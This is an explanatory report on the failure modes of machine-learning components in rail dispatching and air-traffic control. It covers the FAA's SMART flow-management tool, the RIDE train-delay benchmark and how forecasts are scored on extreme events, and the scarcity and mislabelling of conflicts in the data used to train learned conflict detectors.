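# How machine-learning components fail in rail scheduling and air-traffic conflict detection

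## Where learned components sit in rail and air traffic control

Railways and air traffic services both have to fit many vehicles into a limited network, keep them a safe distance apart and run them roughly to plan. People working with conventional software do most of this. Operators and researchers have added machine-learning models that predict train delays, propose new train plans, forecast air traffic and, mostly in research, detect aircraft that are going to come too close to each other. These models are learned components, meaning parts of a control or planning system whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from written rules.

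Rail and air traffic control both divide their work into layers, and the consequences of a learned component's error depend a good deal on which layer it is in. The upper layers handle planning hours or months ahead, and mistakes there mostly cause delays. The lower layers act within minutes or seconds to prevent collisions.

### The layers of rail control

The top level of rail scheduling is the timetable, which planners draw up months ahead. It gives every train a path, meaning a track and a time at each point along its route. Two trains on the same track must keep a minimum headway, the shortest interval at which the second can follow without reaching signals that still protect the first. Planners usually add some spare time, called a buffer, to this minimum.

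On the day, dispatchers in control centres keep traffic moving by changing a train's speed, path or platform, according to *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, including staff of the Swiss and German railways. Dispatchers have minutes to decide after an accident or a technical failure, and sometimes a few hours when they can foresee a temporary obstruction. On a dense network, a local decision can affect the whole traffic flow for some time afterwards.

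Suppose a door fault holds train A for six minutes, so it passes a junction at 10:06 instead of 10:00. Train B is due there at 10:04, but the minimum headway is three minutes, so B cannot pass until 10:09 and is five minutes late. Train A has a primary delay, caused by something that happened to the train itself, and train B has a knock-on delay, caused by another train. A third train due at 10:12 still runs on time because the buffer in the timetable has absorbed the remaining delay. When an event such as a blocked track makes the planned timetable impossible to run, the railway has a disruption, and dispatchers must make a new plan by cancelling, rerouting or turning back trains.

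Beneath the dispatcher is the interlocking, the signalling logic that blocks conflicting train routes even if the dispatcher or the software requests them. The last layer is train protection, equipment on the track and the train that applies the brakes when a driver passes a stop signal or goes too fast. If a dispatching program tries to send two trains onto the same piece of track, the interlocking will therefore normally block the route, and the result is a growing delay rather than a collision.

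### The layers of air traffic control

Air traffic control starts with flow management, in which traffic managers compare the number of flights planned for an airport or a piece of airspace with the number it can handle, and delay or reroute flights when there are too many. Airspace is divided into sectors, each managed by one controller or a small team. Supervisors split busy sectors and merge quiet ones. Mussi and colleagues report that supervisors make these decisions without an integrated decision-support system, using information scattered across several platforms.

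Controllers must keep aircraft within a sector apart by at least the separation minimum. En route, under radar, this is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Close to airports, a horizontal minimum of 3 nautical miles is common. Either distance is enough, so an aircraft may pass directly over another if it is 1,000 feet above it. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft have neither distance between them. A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will lose separation unless someone acts, and a detector has to find it early enough for the loss to be prevented. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so they cover the last 5 miles in 20 seconds.

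Conventional conflict detection works from rules and physics. For two aircraft at the same level, let **r** be the position of the second relative to the first and **v** its relative velocity. If both hold their course and speed, they are closest at time

t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and the distance between them is then |**r** + **v**t|. If that distance is below 5 nautical miles, the program reports a conflict. Say that aircraft A flies east at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute, while B is 40 miles east and 36 miles south of it and flies north at the same speed. The formula gives a closest approach of 2.8 miles after 4.75 minutes, which is a conflict. Now let a headwind slow A to 432 knots. The closest approach becomes 5.6 miles and the conflict disappears. Real tools add flight plans, climb rates, wind forecasts and safety margins, but this sensitivity to the predicted trajectory is one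 reason why researchers want to learn trajectories from data.

Controllers use the longer-range predictions to plan some minutes ahead, and resolve the remaining conflicts by giving pilots tactical instructions to turn, climb or change speed. Independent warning systems, called safety nets, provide a last-minute backup. Short-term conflict alert on the ground warns the controller, and collision avoidance equipment on board issues instructions to the pilots to climb or descend.

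### What an error costs in each layer

| Layer | Learned components | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Rail: timetable | Mostly research | Delay that recurs every day |
| Rail: dispatching | Delay prediction in use; rescheduling in trials and research | Delay and extra work for dispatchers |
| Rail: interlocking and train protection | Conventional logic | A lost barrier against collision |
| Air: flow management | In operational use | Delay, or too much traffic in a sector |
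| Air: controller's planning tools | Mostly research; conventional detection in service | Extra work, or a conflict that comes to light late |
| Air: tactical separation | Mostly research; controllers decide | Loss of separation |
| Air: safety nets | Conventional logic | The loss of the last barrier against collision |

An error in a planning layer can increase workload in the safety layers, even where the planning software cannot give instructions to aircraft. If a flow forecast is too low, too many aircraft enter a sector, and the controller there has to find and resolve more conflicts in the same time. Mussi and colleagues note that more aircraft in a sector can strain the controller and raise the risk of critical events.

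### SMART, a learned planning layer in service

The largest current deployment is in the United States. On 21 September 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, began limited use of the Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) platform around Washington's three main airports. The supplier is Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already sells similar software to airline dispatchers. Its 12-year contract is worth nearly $876 million, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

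SMART is a flow management tool. It uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity. The contract also covers a second platform, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which will replace the FAA's ageing traffic flow system. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* describes SMART as an enhancement within FMDS. Shepardson reported in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that an early task is to reschedule flights after bad-weather cancellations. Coordinating schedules and trajectories before departure is planned for later.

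Some of the public alarm about SMART comes from the word "conflict", which the FAA uses here to mean a clash between schedules and capacity. Controllers remain responsible for separation. The FAA's one-page description, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, says the system will identify "potential conflicts before they occur", which sounds like detecting aircraft on course to lose separation, but it also calls SMART a planning layer and refers to operational conflicts that may only come to light at the gate or on the taxiway. CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026) reports that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford used the word in the same sense in October, when he said the agency would give airlines recommendations on their schedules to reduce conflicts.

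Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, reports that specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the FAA's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities concerned, and local managers decide whether to act. These checks guard against bad recommendations but protect less well against missing ones. If the forecast fails to show a coming overload, the reviewers have nothing to reject and must notice the problem from other sources.

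The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said in a statement that it had "not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not speak to its effect on controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. Dave Riley, a retired controller, told the article's reporters that SMART would be one more tool and doubted that it would do much about the shortage of controllers. The airlines' trade association was enthusiastic about SMART.

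Members of Congress objected more sharply. In a letter of 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports, and that several sources had told them front-line staff had only a few days' notice of the launch, or none (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They also asked why the FAA had chosen Washington, where a collision between an airliner and a military helicopter killed 67 people in January 2025. Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, the congressional audit body, to examine the FAA's risk assessments and determine whether the FAA had set measurable standards for SMART's safety and reliability.

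Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, had already responded to the broader fear in an interview in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* "The machine never makes a decision," he said, and he invited critics to come and look at the technology. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the tool essentially "dumb AI". Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes SMART as predictive machine learning, not generative AI. The House Democrats who wanted an audit therefore seem mistaken to have worried that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information", a fault people associate with text-generating models. But a predictive model can still make wrong forecasts with high confidence. The request for test results is still reasonable even if a human makes the final decision, because that person needs to know how often the forecast is right.

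Duffy had said at the launch that the FAA would "slow roll" the system and that travellers might see a gradual improvement by the following summer. The FAA did not pause the rollout, and on 10 November, seven weeks after the launch, it announced that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres. It reported that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is three to four flights a day, and 30 hours saved in total. These savings are estimates, because they compare the route each aircraft flew with one it did not fly, and the figures do not include a count of failed forecasts. Davis reports that, according to officials, phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the expansion. Pope notes that the FAA's 10 November update did not address the lawmakers' questions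 on those points.

Three days after the announcement, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop departures nationwide for more than four hours. Suspicion immediately fell on SMART. Duffy said SMART could not have played a part because it has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that controllers use to follow aircraft near airports and en route (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). The next day, he blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance (Boggs, 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*). If so, the ground stop was a failure of conventional equipment. It is still relevant to learned components because Duffy spoke of inconsistent radar data that afternoon, and the FAA lists real-time position updates among the inputs of FMDS. Bad data could reach the planning layer that way, although Ryan reported no sign that it did.

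### What "96 per cent" might mean

There is one figure for the quality of the underlying models. On 28 May 2026, before the contract award, Bedford told an aviation conference that three vendors (Thales, Palantir and Air Space Intelligence) had each built a digital twin of American airspace, a computer model that imitates the real system's traffic. He said all three represented how the airspace actually works "at about a 96% confidence level". CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026) gives no metric, test data or period for this figure, so it is very weak evidence of the models' quality.

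Bedford's 96% figure could be the share of flights whose path the twin predicted within some tolerance. In that case, 400 flights in every 10,000 fell outside the tolerance, and the value of the result depends on how wide the tolerance was and whether the prediction came ten minutes or ten hours ahead. The figure could also be a statistical confidence level, which describes how often a range contains the true value. A twin can score well on that measure by giving wide ranges, but a forecast of "between 5 and 25 aircraft" is of little use to a supervisor who must decide whether to split a sector.

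The 96 per cent may be the share of predictions that were correct. That share is hard to interpret without the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the event occurs. If a sector exceeded its capacity in 4 per cent of quarter-hours, a model that never predicted an overload would be right 96 per cent of the time and miss every overload. Ordinary days also dominate any yearly average, but the FAA needs the tool most on days with storms. Three competing products all reached about the same figure, so it is probably a rounded impression or a shared pass mark rather than three separate measurements, though this is a guess. A more useful report would give the share of overloads that each twin predicted a stated number of hours ahead, along with its false alarms, and would show bad-weather days separately.

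### Rail dispatching and AI4REALNET

In rail, the corresponding step is to let a learned component propose or carry out the dispatcher's decisions. Mussi and colleagues describe two arrangements that network operators are exploring. In the more automated one, the system monitors trains and tracks, detects a problem, chooses a response and executes it, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as train priorities or the delay at which it intervenes. In the other, the dispatcher and the software work on the plan together. The software suggests alternatives or checks the dispatcher's ideas, and the dispatcher accounts for circumstances the software has no data on. This second arrangement resembles SMART's chain of review, but a dispatcher facing a blocked line may have only minutes for it. Mussi and colleagues add that real-world examples of people and AI systems learning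 from each other in this way remain limited.

Much of the work still takes place in simulators. For example, AI4REALNET, a European research project on electricity grids, railways and air traffic, runs trials in two open simulation environments, FLATLAND for trains and BlueSky for aircraft. It studies three levels of control: full human control, joint learning by people and AI, and full control by AI. Its report for the year to September 2025, in *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* (CORDIS), lists reinforcement-learning agents for railways and power grids, which learn by trial and error against a reward. For air traffic, it describes an optimisation method that helps supervisors divide airspace into sectors, a planning task quite different from keeping aircraft apart.

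The project has also defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, and has built programs that inject simulated failures and cyberattacks to test how well an agent recovers. This is closer to what the lawmakers wanted from the FAA than anything in the public record on SMART. But the project's summary does not give the scores. It reports that one agent, which learned by imitation, outperformed others that used deep reinforcement learning, but not by how much or in which scenarios. Even a good score in FLATLAND would not show how the agent copes with the late and incomplete information of a real control centre.

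## How train delay predictors fail when a disruption begins

A delay predictor estimates how late each train will be at the next few points on its route. Railways can use these estimates to inform passengers and to help dispatchers decide, for example, which of two trains should go through a junction first. On most days, a simple forecast that assumes each train's current delay will continue works well, because a train that is three minutes late now will usually be about three minutes late at the next station. Prediction becomes harder when a line closes or a train breaks down, because delays then start to grow for reasons that do not appear in the earlier figures.

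### From a snapshot to a forecast

*RIDE* (2026), an open dataset and benchmark published in June, measures in detail how such predictors perform. It covers 94.5 million events on the Belgian passenger network from 2023 to 2025, where an event is the arrival, departure or passage of one train at one location. *RIDE* trains the models on data from 2023 and 2024 and tests them on data from 2025. This resembles real service, where a model always works on a period later than its training data.

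Each snapshot records the state of the whole network at one moment and includes about 210 active trains. The model is trained on 50,000 snapshots and tested on 10,000. For every train, it receives the timings and delays of the train's last 15 events, the timetable for its next 15, and the number and average delay of the trains on the track ahead. It also receives the train's type, the time and date, and the weather. It then predicts the delay at each of the next 15 events, which extend about 40 minutes ahead on average.

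The simplest of the seven models, the translation baseline, predicts that a train will keep its last known delay. Railways commonly use this method in operation. If a train is three minutes late at the snapshot, the baseline predicts that it will be three minutes late at all 15 events. RIDE raises the predicted delay for a train that is already overdue at its next event. The second model, graph-event, also involves no machine learning in the usual sense. It simulates the trains moving along the tracks at typical speeds and keeps at least 40 seconds between trains on the same link.

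The other five are learned components. XGBoost is an ensemble of decision trees. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain neural network. The LSTM is a neural network that processes one train's events in sequence, and the Transformer relates all the trains in a snapshot to each other. The graph neural network (GNN) represents trains and stations as connected points and passes information along the connections. All five predict how much the delay will change and add that to the last known delay.

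### Why average error favours small changes

RIDE trained the five learned models to minimise absolute error, the size of the gap between the predicted and actual values. The best forecast under this rule is the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. Suppose a train has a nine-in-ten chance of keeping its present delay and a one-in-ten chance of falling another 20 minutes behind. A forecast of no change has an average error of 2 minutes. The average error rises to 3.6 minutes for a forecast of 2 extra minutes, which is the mean, and to 18 minutes for a forecast of 20 extra minutes. The model therefore does best by predicting no change, and its forecast gives no sign of the one-in-ten risk.

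The models also used the square root of the change in delay, which compresses large values. During training, a difference between 900 and 1,600 seconds (roots of 30 and 40) counted the same as one between 0 and 100 seconds (roots of 0 and 10). The median is still the ideal forecast with the square root, but training probably does less to correct an imperfect model's errors on long delays.

Large increases are also rare. The baseline's root mean squared error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors, was 233 seconds over the whole test. Where delay grew by more than ten minutes, its mean error was 1,260 seconds. Such cases can make up at most 3.4 per cent of the total (233²/1,260²), because a larger share would by itself push the overall figure above 233 seconds. The imbalance is more extreme in conflict detection.

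The table gives RIDE's main results in seconds. The last four columns show the mean absolute error for cases where the delay changed by the stated amount after the snapshot.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | Delay fell by over 5 min | Delay fell by under 0.5 min | Delay grew by 5–10 min | Delay grew by over 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.65 | 233.42 | 428.1 | 14.7 | 408.5 | 1,260.2 |
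| Graph-event | 88.41 | 232.48 | 169.6 | 31.2 | 398.2 | 1,259.3 |
| MLP | 77.20 | 203.21 | 235.5 | 28.9 | 322.9 | 1,053.6 |
| XGBoost | 76.58 | 203.46 | 265.3 | 24.9 | 324.0 | 1,062.3 |
| LSTM | 74.62 | 202.63 | 200.3 | 29.0 | 314.3 | 1,046.4 |
| Transformer | 74.54 | 195.39 | 197.1 | 27.8 | 312.3 | 968.5 |
| GNN | 73.62 | 194.56 | 197.8 | 29.2 | 299.5 | 970.5 |

The GNN has the lowest average error, 24 per cent below the baseline. The five learned models' average errors are within four seconds of each other, and RIDE's developers conclude that better inputs may now help as much as better architectures. When delay falls by less than half a minute, the baseline beats every learned model, with an error of 14.7 seconds compared with 29.2 for the GNN. When delay grows by more than ten minutes, the graph-event model is no better than the baseline. This makes sense because the model simulates every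 train moving at a typical speed and includes nothing that would stop one.

The GNN predicts falls in delay better than rises of similar size. The baseline always predicts no change, so its error in each column is the average change: a fall of 7.1 minutes in the third column of figures and a rise of 6.8 minutes in the fifth. The GNN's error is 54 per cent lower than the baseline's for the falls but only 27 per cent lower for the rises. A train can normally regain seven minutes only if it is already at least that late, and the timetable shows where it has time to spare. The model's inputs include both the current delay and the timetable, but often nothing comparable that indicates a coming rise. *Predicting Delayed Trajectories Using Network Features* (Kämpere and Alsahag, 2025) describes a similar asymmetry in an entry to a 2018 competition on Dutch trains. The entry's model predicted whether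 a delay would fall, rise or stay the same over the next 20 minutes, and was significantly better at predicting falls.

### What the errors mean for a dispatcher

The baseline's advantage on small changes has little practical value for a dispatcher, because nobody reorders trains over 15 seconds. Large increases matter more. In those cases, the average train lost 21 minutes after the snapshot, and the GNN's forecast was off by an average of 16 minutes. The GNN must therefore have predicted at least 290 of the 1,260 seconds on average, or nearly five minutes. The actual figure is probably not much higher, since few forecasts can have overshot such a large increase.

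A learned model can forecast a delay more accurately than the baseline and still lead to the same wrong decision. Suppose train A is due at a junction at 10:00 and train B at 10:08, after which they share a track with a three-minute headway. Train A is two minutes late when a fault stops it, and it will lose another 21 minutes. The baseline forecasts that A will arrive at 10:02, and a learned model that anticipates five of the extra minutes forecasts 10:07. On either forecast, letting A go first looks sensible because B would pass by 10:10, at most two minutes late. But A arrives at 10:23. If the dispatcher has held B for A, B passes at 10:26, 18 minutes late, although sending B first would not have delayed A.

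Later snapshots would show A falling further behind, so the dispatcher could still change the order if B had not yet committed to its route. The harm from the first forecast depends on how quickly the next one corrects it, which RIDE does not measure because it scores each snapshot separately.

The average error for large delay increases may also understate the models' error in the first minutes of a disruption, because it combines trains that have just met a new problem with trains about to get stuck behind one that is already late. RIDE's developers attribute the good results of the GNN and the Transformer in these cases to learned interactions between trains, which help with the second group. If they are right, the error for the first train to reach a blockage is probably larger than 970 seconds.

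### The forecaster's dilemma

The last column is a questionable measure of failure because RIDE sorts the cases by outcomes that nobody knew at the time of the forecast. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed that this kind of sorting can make the best possible forecast look worse than a bad one. If people judge forecasts only after catastrophes, they wrote, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

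Scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favour a biased forecast, as a simulation of 10,000 outcomes showed. One third of the variance was predictable and the rest was chance. The perfect forecast used all of the predictable part. An "extremist" forecast used the same information but added 2.5 every time, a large bias given that the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. Over all cases, the mean absolute error was 0.64 for the perfect forecast and 2.51 for the extremist one. On the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the extremist forecast had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35. Extreme outcomes are mostly cases in which chance pushed the result upwards, so the perfect forecast reaches only a third of their value on average.

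The same trick would work on RIDE. Adding ten minutes to every forecast from the translation baseline would cut its error from 1,260 seconds to 660 in cases where delay grew by more than ten minutes, far better than the GNN's 970. But the average error over all cases would rise to at least 503 seconds, more than five times the original figure, and passengers on thousands of punctual trains would be told to expect delays.

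The GNN reduces the mean squared error by about 30 per cent compared with the baseline. In the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, an ideal forecast that explained 30 per cent of the variance would, on average, predict a value 30 per cent as large as an extreme outcome. The GNN's figure was at least 23 per cent. The comparison is rough, because train delays are far more skewed than the simulated outcomes and the GNN aims at the median. But it suggests that much of the shortfall comes from limited information, which a better algorithm would not fix. This is a fair defence of the model as a forecaster, but it gives the dispatcher no more warning.

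It also affects comparisons between the models. On the largest increases, XGBoost has an error of 1,062 seconds and the GNN 970, but RIDE describes XGBoost's predictions as comparatively conservative, and less conservative predictions have an advantage in this column whether or not they are better informed. The GNN's lower error over all cases is stronger evidence in its favour. RIDE's breakdown by time horizon has a related problem. The GNN's error rises from 25.8 seconds for events in the next five minutes to 252.2 for those more than 45 minutes ahead, but the benchmark groups events by when they actually occurred, so the last group contains a disproportionate number of trains that lost time on the way.

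Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting by the forecast instead. An analyst would take every case in which a model predicted an increase in delay of more than ten minutes and check what followed. Dispatchers can use the result directly because they see the forecast on their screens. However, this check reveals little about a model that hardly ever predicts a large increase, and training on absolute error discourages such predictions.

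### Scoring probabilities

A better solution is to ask for probabilities and score them on every case, with more weight on long delays. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the delay will grow by no more than z minutes, and let 1{y ≤ z} equal 1 if the actual growth y was no more than z, and 0 otherwise. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score is

∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² w(z) dz

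and a lower score is better. If w(z) is 1 everywhere, this is the ordinary score. To concentrate on disruptions, an analyst can set w(z) to 0 below ten minutes and 1 above. Quiet days still count, since a forecaster who puts a high probability on long delays pays a penalty whenever they do not occur.

The earlier train, with its one-in-ten chance of losing 20 minutes, illustrates this at a single threshold, z = 10. An honest forecaster gives a long delay a probability of 10 per cent, an alarmist gives it 90 per cent, and a third forecaster always gives it zero. Their average squared errors are 0.09, 0.73 and 0.10, so the honest forecaster does best. If only the days with long delays were scored, the alarmist's error would be 0.01 and the honest forecaster's 0.81.

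The honest forecaster scores only slightly better than the one who never warns, and it would take many cases to establish the difference. Lerch and colleagues themselves found reasons to doubt that weighted scores are better than ordinary ones at identifying the better forecast. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues in response that weighted scores are useful when the user cares about only one range of outcomes, since a forecast may be good there and poor elsewhere. This would apply to a railway that kept the translation baseline for normal running and consulted a learned model only about disruptions.

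RIDE's models return a single number for each event, and Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy for forecasts of that kind. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, found one by splitting the usual error into parts for different ranges of values. With absolute error and a ten-minute threshold, the upper part is the difference between forecast and outcome after any value below ten minutes is raised to ten. A forecast of no growth before a 21-minute increase gives an error of 11, and a forecast of 25 minutes before no growth gives 15. This score penalizes both misses and false alarms, and anyone with the predictions of RIDE's models could compute it without retraining them. The best forecast is still the median, so a model would again score well by ignoring a one-in-ten risk, which only a probability can express to a dispatcher.

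These methods come largely from weather forecasting, and Taggart notes that the UK Met Office has used a weighted score to report how well it predicts temperature extremes. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (2022) extends the approach to forecasts of several outcomes at once and to checks of whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Both would be useful in rail, because a blocked line delays many trains together and the dispatcher has to plan for all of them.

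### A learned model that lost to persistence

RIDE's learned models beat the simple baseline on average, but learned models do not always do so. *Deep Learning to Identify the Spatio-Temporal Cascading Effects of Train Delays* (Nguyen and Li, 2025) tested a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each connection between train events, on data covering over 40 per cent of the Dutch passenger network. The model forecast several events ahead, using its own predictions as inputs for the later steps, as it would have to in service. One part predicted whether a train would be late, and another estimated by how much.

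The simplest serious method that Nguyen and Li compared with the attention network was persistence, which repeats the delay from two stops earlier and so resembles RIDE's translation baseline. Over 30 randomly chosen days, persistence had a mean absolute error of 0.97 minutes, and the attention network had 1.09. The network had slightly higher precision, the share of predicted delays that occurred, at 62 per cent against 61 per cent for persistence. Nguyen and Li consider this a crucial advantage because dispatchers stop trusting a tool that raises false alarms.

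The advantage looks small in absolute numbers. About 379 of every 1,000 events in the test were late. The attention network correctly identified 173 of these and raised 105 false alarms, while persistence identified 185 and raised 120. The network would therefore have given dispatchers 15 fewer false alarms but missed 12 more delays. Any delay above zero counted as late, so either method scored a success when it correctly predicted that a late train would stay late. The result therefore provides very little evidence of how either method performs at the start of a disruption.

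Nguyen and Li also shuffled the values of each input in turn to measure how much the predictions worsened. The earlier delay mattered more than 70 times as much as any other input, so the network had largely learned a version of persistence. They report that it systematically underestimated large delays, which they attribute to a logarithmic scale and an output cap that they had added to keep it stable. They had limited computing power for tuning, so a better-tuned version might have beaten persistence on average error.

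*The Bounds of Improvements Toward Real-Time Forecast of Multi-Scenario Train Delays* had already observed in 2022 that deep learning failed to improve predictions when delays were rare. The paper added indicators of how well each station and section of line recovers, and rules that label the state of a delay. It reported that a random forest with these additions outperformed the leading methods of the time. RIDE's newer models improve on the baseline for large increases in delay, but they still miss about three quarters of the increase.

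### Information missing at the start of a disruption

Tang, Liu and Lin point out in *Predicting primary delay of train services using graph-embedding based machine learning* that a primary delay depends only on the unexpected event that causes it, however punctual the train was before. This is a problem for predictors that rely on earlier delays. When RIDE's developers removed groups of inputs from the MLP one at a time, in a smaller version of the benchmark, removing past delays increased its average error the most. Yet those delays are ordinary before a breakdown. Removing the weather made almost no difference, so weather data seems to do little to compensate, at least in the form of hourly readings.

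None of RIDE's inputs gives the cause of a disruption or its expected length. A train stopped at a red signal may be waiting three minutes for another train to clear the junction, 45 minutes for repairs to failed points ahead, or two hours for police to reopen the line. In the first minute, the snapshot can be the same in all three cases. Short waits are much more common, so a model that predicts the median will forecast a short wait. The dispatcher may already know from a phone call with the driver or the maintenance team that the wait will be longer.

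The model's inputs also omit the dispatcher's next decision. Trains behind the blockage may lose ten minutes each if the dispatcher reroutes them or 45 if the dispatcher holds them, and if some turn back early, others may run almost on time. A model trained on past outcomes reflects dispatchers' past decisions, but it cannot determine which decision is coming now. RIDE's journey records include only services that ran, so a train that the dispatcher cancels outright has no delay to predict. Nguyen and Li likewise say that their network does not account for real-time rerouting, and they propose adding disruption information as an input in future work.

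Adding the disruption's expected duration as an input would help, but developers would have to record dispatchers' estimates as they were made. True durations are easy to collect afterwards, but a model trained on them would learn to rely on a precise figure that nobody has in the first minutes. In service, it would use an early guess of 30 minutes as if it were exact. Training on past estimates and their errors would let the model learn how much weight to give a new estimate.

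## How conflict detectors learn from very few conflicts

Conflicts between aircraft are much rarer in air traffic data than large delays are in railway data. Almost every pair of aircraft in a sector passes at a safe distance. Many pairs that would have come too close also pass safely, because a controller turns one of them in time. A learned conflict detector therefore has few conflicts to learn from, and the traffic record shows many of those as safe passes.

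### From a pair of aircraft to an alert

A learned detector can estimate the risk of a conflict from the outcomes of similar pairs of aircraft in the past, whereas conventional software projects flight paths. *Machine Learning classification techniques applied to static air traffic conflict detection* (Pérez-Castán, Pérez-Sanz and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple learned detector built in Madrid. It makes a single prediction for each pair, when one of the aircraft enters a sector of Swiss upper airspace.

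Each case in the data is a pair of aircraft, so a sector with 20 aircraft gives 190 cases. For each pair, the developers calculate the model's numerical inputs, called features. The Madrid detector used 18 features. Twelve were the longitude, latitude, altitude, ground speed, climb rate and heading of each aircraft, and the other six described the pair, including the distance between them and the difference in their headings. The data came from ADS-B, the signal in which an aircraft broadcasts its own position and speed.

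Each pair of aircraft in the training data also needs a label. In Madrid, the label was 1 if the two aircraft later came within 10 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other, and 0 otherwise. Pérez-Castán and colleagues call such an encounter a situation of interest. They doubled the usual 5-nautical-mile horizontal minimum because the predictions' uncertainty was hard to quantify. The wider limit also gives the model more positive cases.

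Training adjusts the model's rules until its scores, which lie between 0 and 1, match the labels as closely as possible. In use, the software compares each new pair's score with an alert threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a pair with a score of 0.7 triggers an alert.

### Why the record shows so few conflicts

Losses of separation are rare because the whole system, from route design to the controller in the previous sector, works to prevent them. Fifteen days of Swiss traffic, or 7,116 trajectories, did not contain enough close encounters to train the Madrid detector. Its developers shifted the times at which aircraft entered the sector so that more of them would come close to each other, but still only 5 per cent of the cases were situations of interest.

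The record also hides conflicts that controllers resolved. Suppose two aircraft at the same level are on course to pass 2 miles apart in eight minutes. The controller turns one of them, and they pass 8 miles apart. A program that labels pairs by their recorded minimum distance marks this one as free of conflict. A detector needs the chance of losing separation if nobody acts, but a model trained on such labels learns the chance while a controller is at work, which is close to zero even for aircraft that were heading straight for each other. *Detecting Controllers' Actions in Past Mode S Data by Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection* also identifies controllers' regulation of the recorded trajectories as an obstacle to learning from past traffic.

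One way to work around the shortage of conflicts is to train a model to predict the controller's intervention. Bastas and Vouros (2022), in *Data-driven prediction of Air Traffic Controllers reactions to resolving conflicts*, propose deep-learning models of when and how a controller will react to a conflict. A detector trained this way also copies controllers' oversights. If controllers tend to notice a certain kind of slow convergence late, the model will learn to predict a late reaction, even though those are the cases where a warning would help most.

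### Reconstructing the missing conflicts

The alternative is to estimate where the aircraft would have gone without the instruction. Researchers look for the point where an aircraft left its expected route, level or speed. They take both aircraft's positions and speeds just before that point, project them forward along their original plans and calculate the closest approach. If that distance is below the separation minimum, they label the pair as a conflict.

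Several groups are collecting data for this. For *A Catalogue of Deconfliction Actions Extracted from Historical ADS-B Data*, Gaume, Olive and colleagues collected controllers' interventions from recorded flights. For *Identifying Potential Conflicts and Corresponding Resolutions in the Upper Airspace*, Renkhoff, at the German Aerospace Center, searched historical traffic for potential conflicts and their solutions. The same reasoning also applies to future traffic. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, an agent that simulates all aircraft plans ahead and flags any pair that would lose separation if radio contact with the whole sector failed. The paper calls these projections counterfactual trajectories.

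A reconstructed label is only as accurate as the projection behind it, and a headwind can be enough to remove a conflict, as in the earlier example of two crossing aircraft. If a projection gives a distance of 4 miles and its errors have a standard deviation of 2 miles, the true distance would have been below 5 miles in about 69 per cent of such cases, and the label "conflict" would be wrong in the other 31 per cent.

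A recorded turn doesn't prove there was a conflict, either. Olive (2019) found that the most abnormal trajectories in a set of recorded flights came from poor weather, while controllers' tactical actions produced smaller anomalies. Controllers also intervene when there is no conflict under the separation rule. Degaugue, Gotteland and Durand (2021) point out in *Learning Uncertainty Parameters for Tactical Conflict Resolution* that controllers generally add their own margins to the 5 miles and 1,000 feet.

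Other interventions leave little trace. A controller may resolve a conflict by holding back a clearance to climb, and the aircraft then stays at its level. Gaume's thesis, *Extracting Lateral Deconfliction Manoeuvres and Uncertainty Parameters* (2025), covers sideways manoeuvres, which are easier to see. Even then, the track changes only after the controller has spoken and the pilot has responded. If the projection starts too late, the aircraft is already turning away and the conflict does not appear in it. *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications* (Krauth, Gaume and colleagues, 2026) uses radio messages to measure the time between the detection of a conflict and the corrective action, which could help to place the starting point.

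Faulty records can also make conflicts appear where none occurred. *On Demand Data Analysis and Filtering for Inaccurate Flight Trajectories* (2014) describes a simple search for losses of separation in one day of recorded operations. Many trajectories in the dataset had not received proper updates, and the search returned many apparently unresolved conflicts. Filtering out the unreliable segments cut the number of high-risk conflicts by two orders of magnitude.

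Small error rates in the labels badly distort training when real conflicts are so scarce. If a million aircraft pairs include 100 real conflicts, and the labelling method wrongly marks 0.1 per cent of the safe pairs as conflicts, it adds about 1,000 false conflicts to the 100 real ones. About nine in ten of the conflict examples the model learns from are then safe pairs.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

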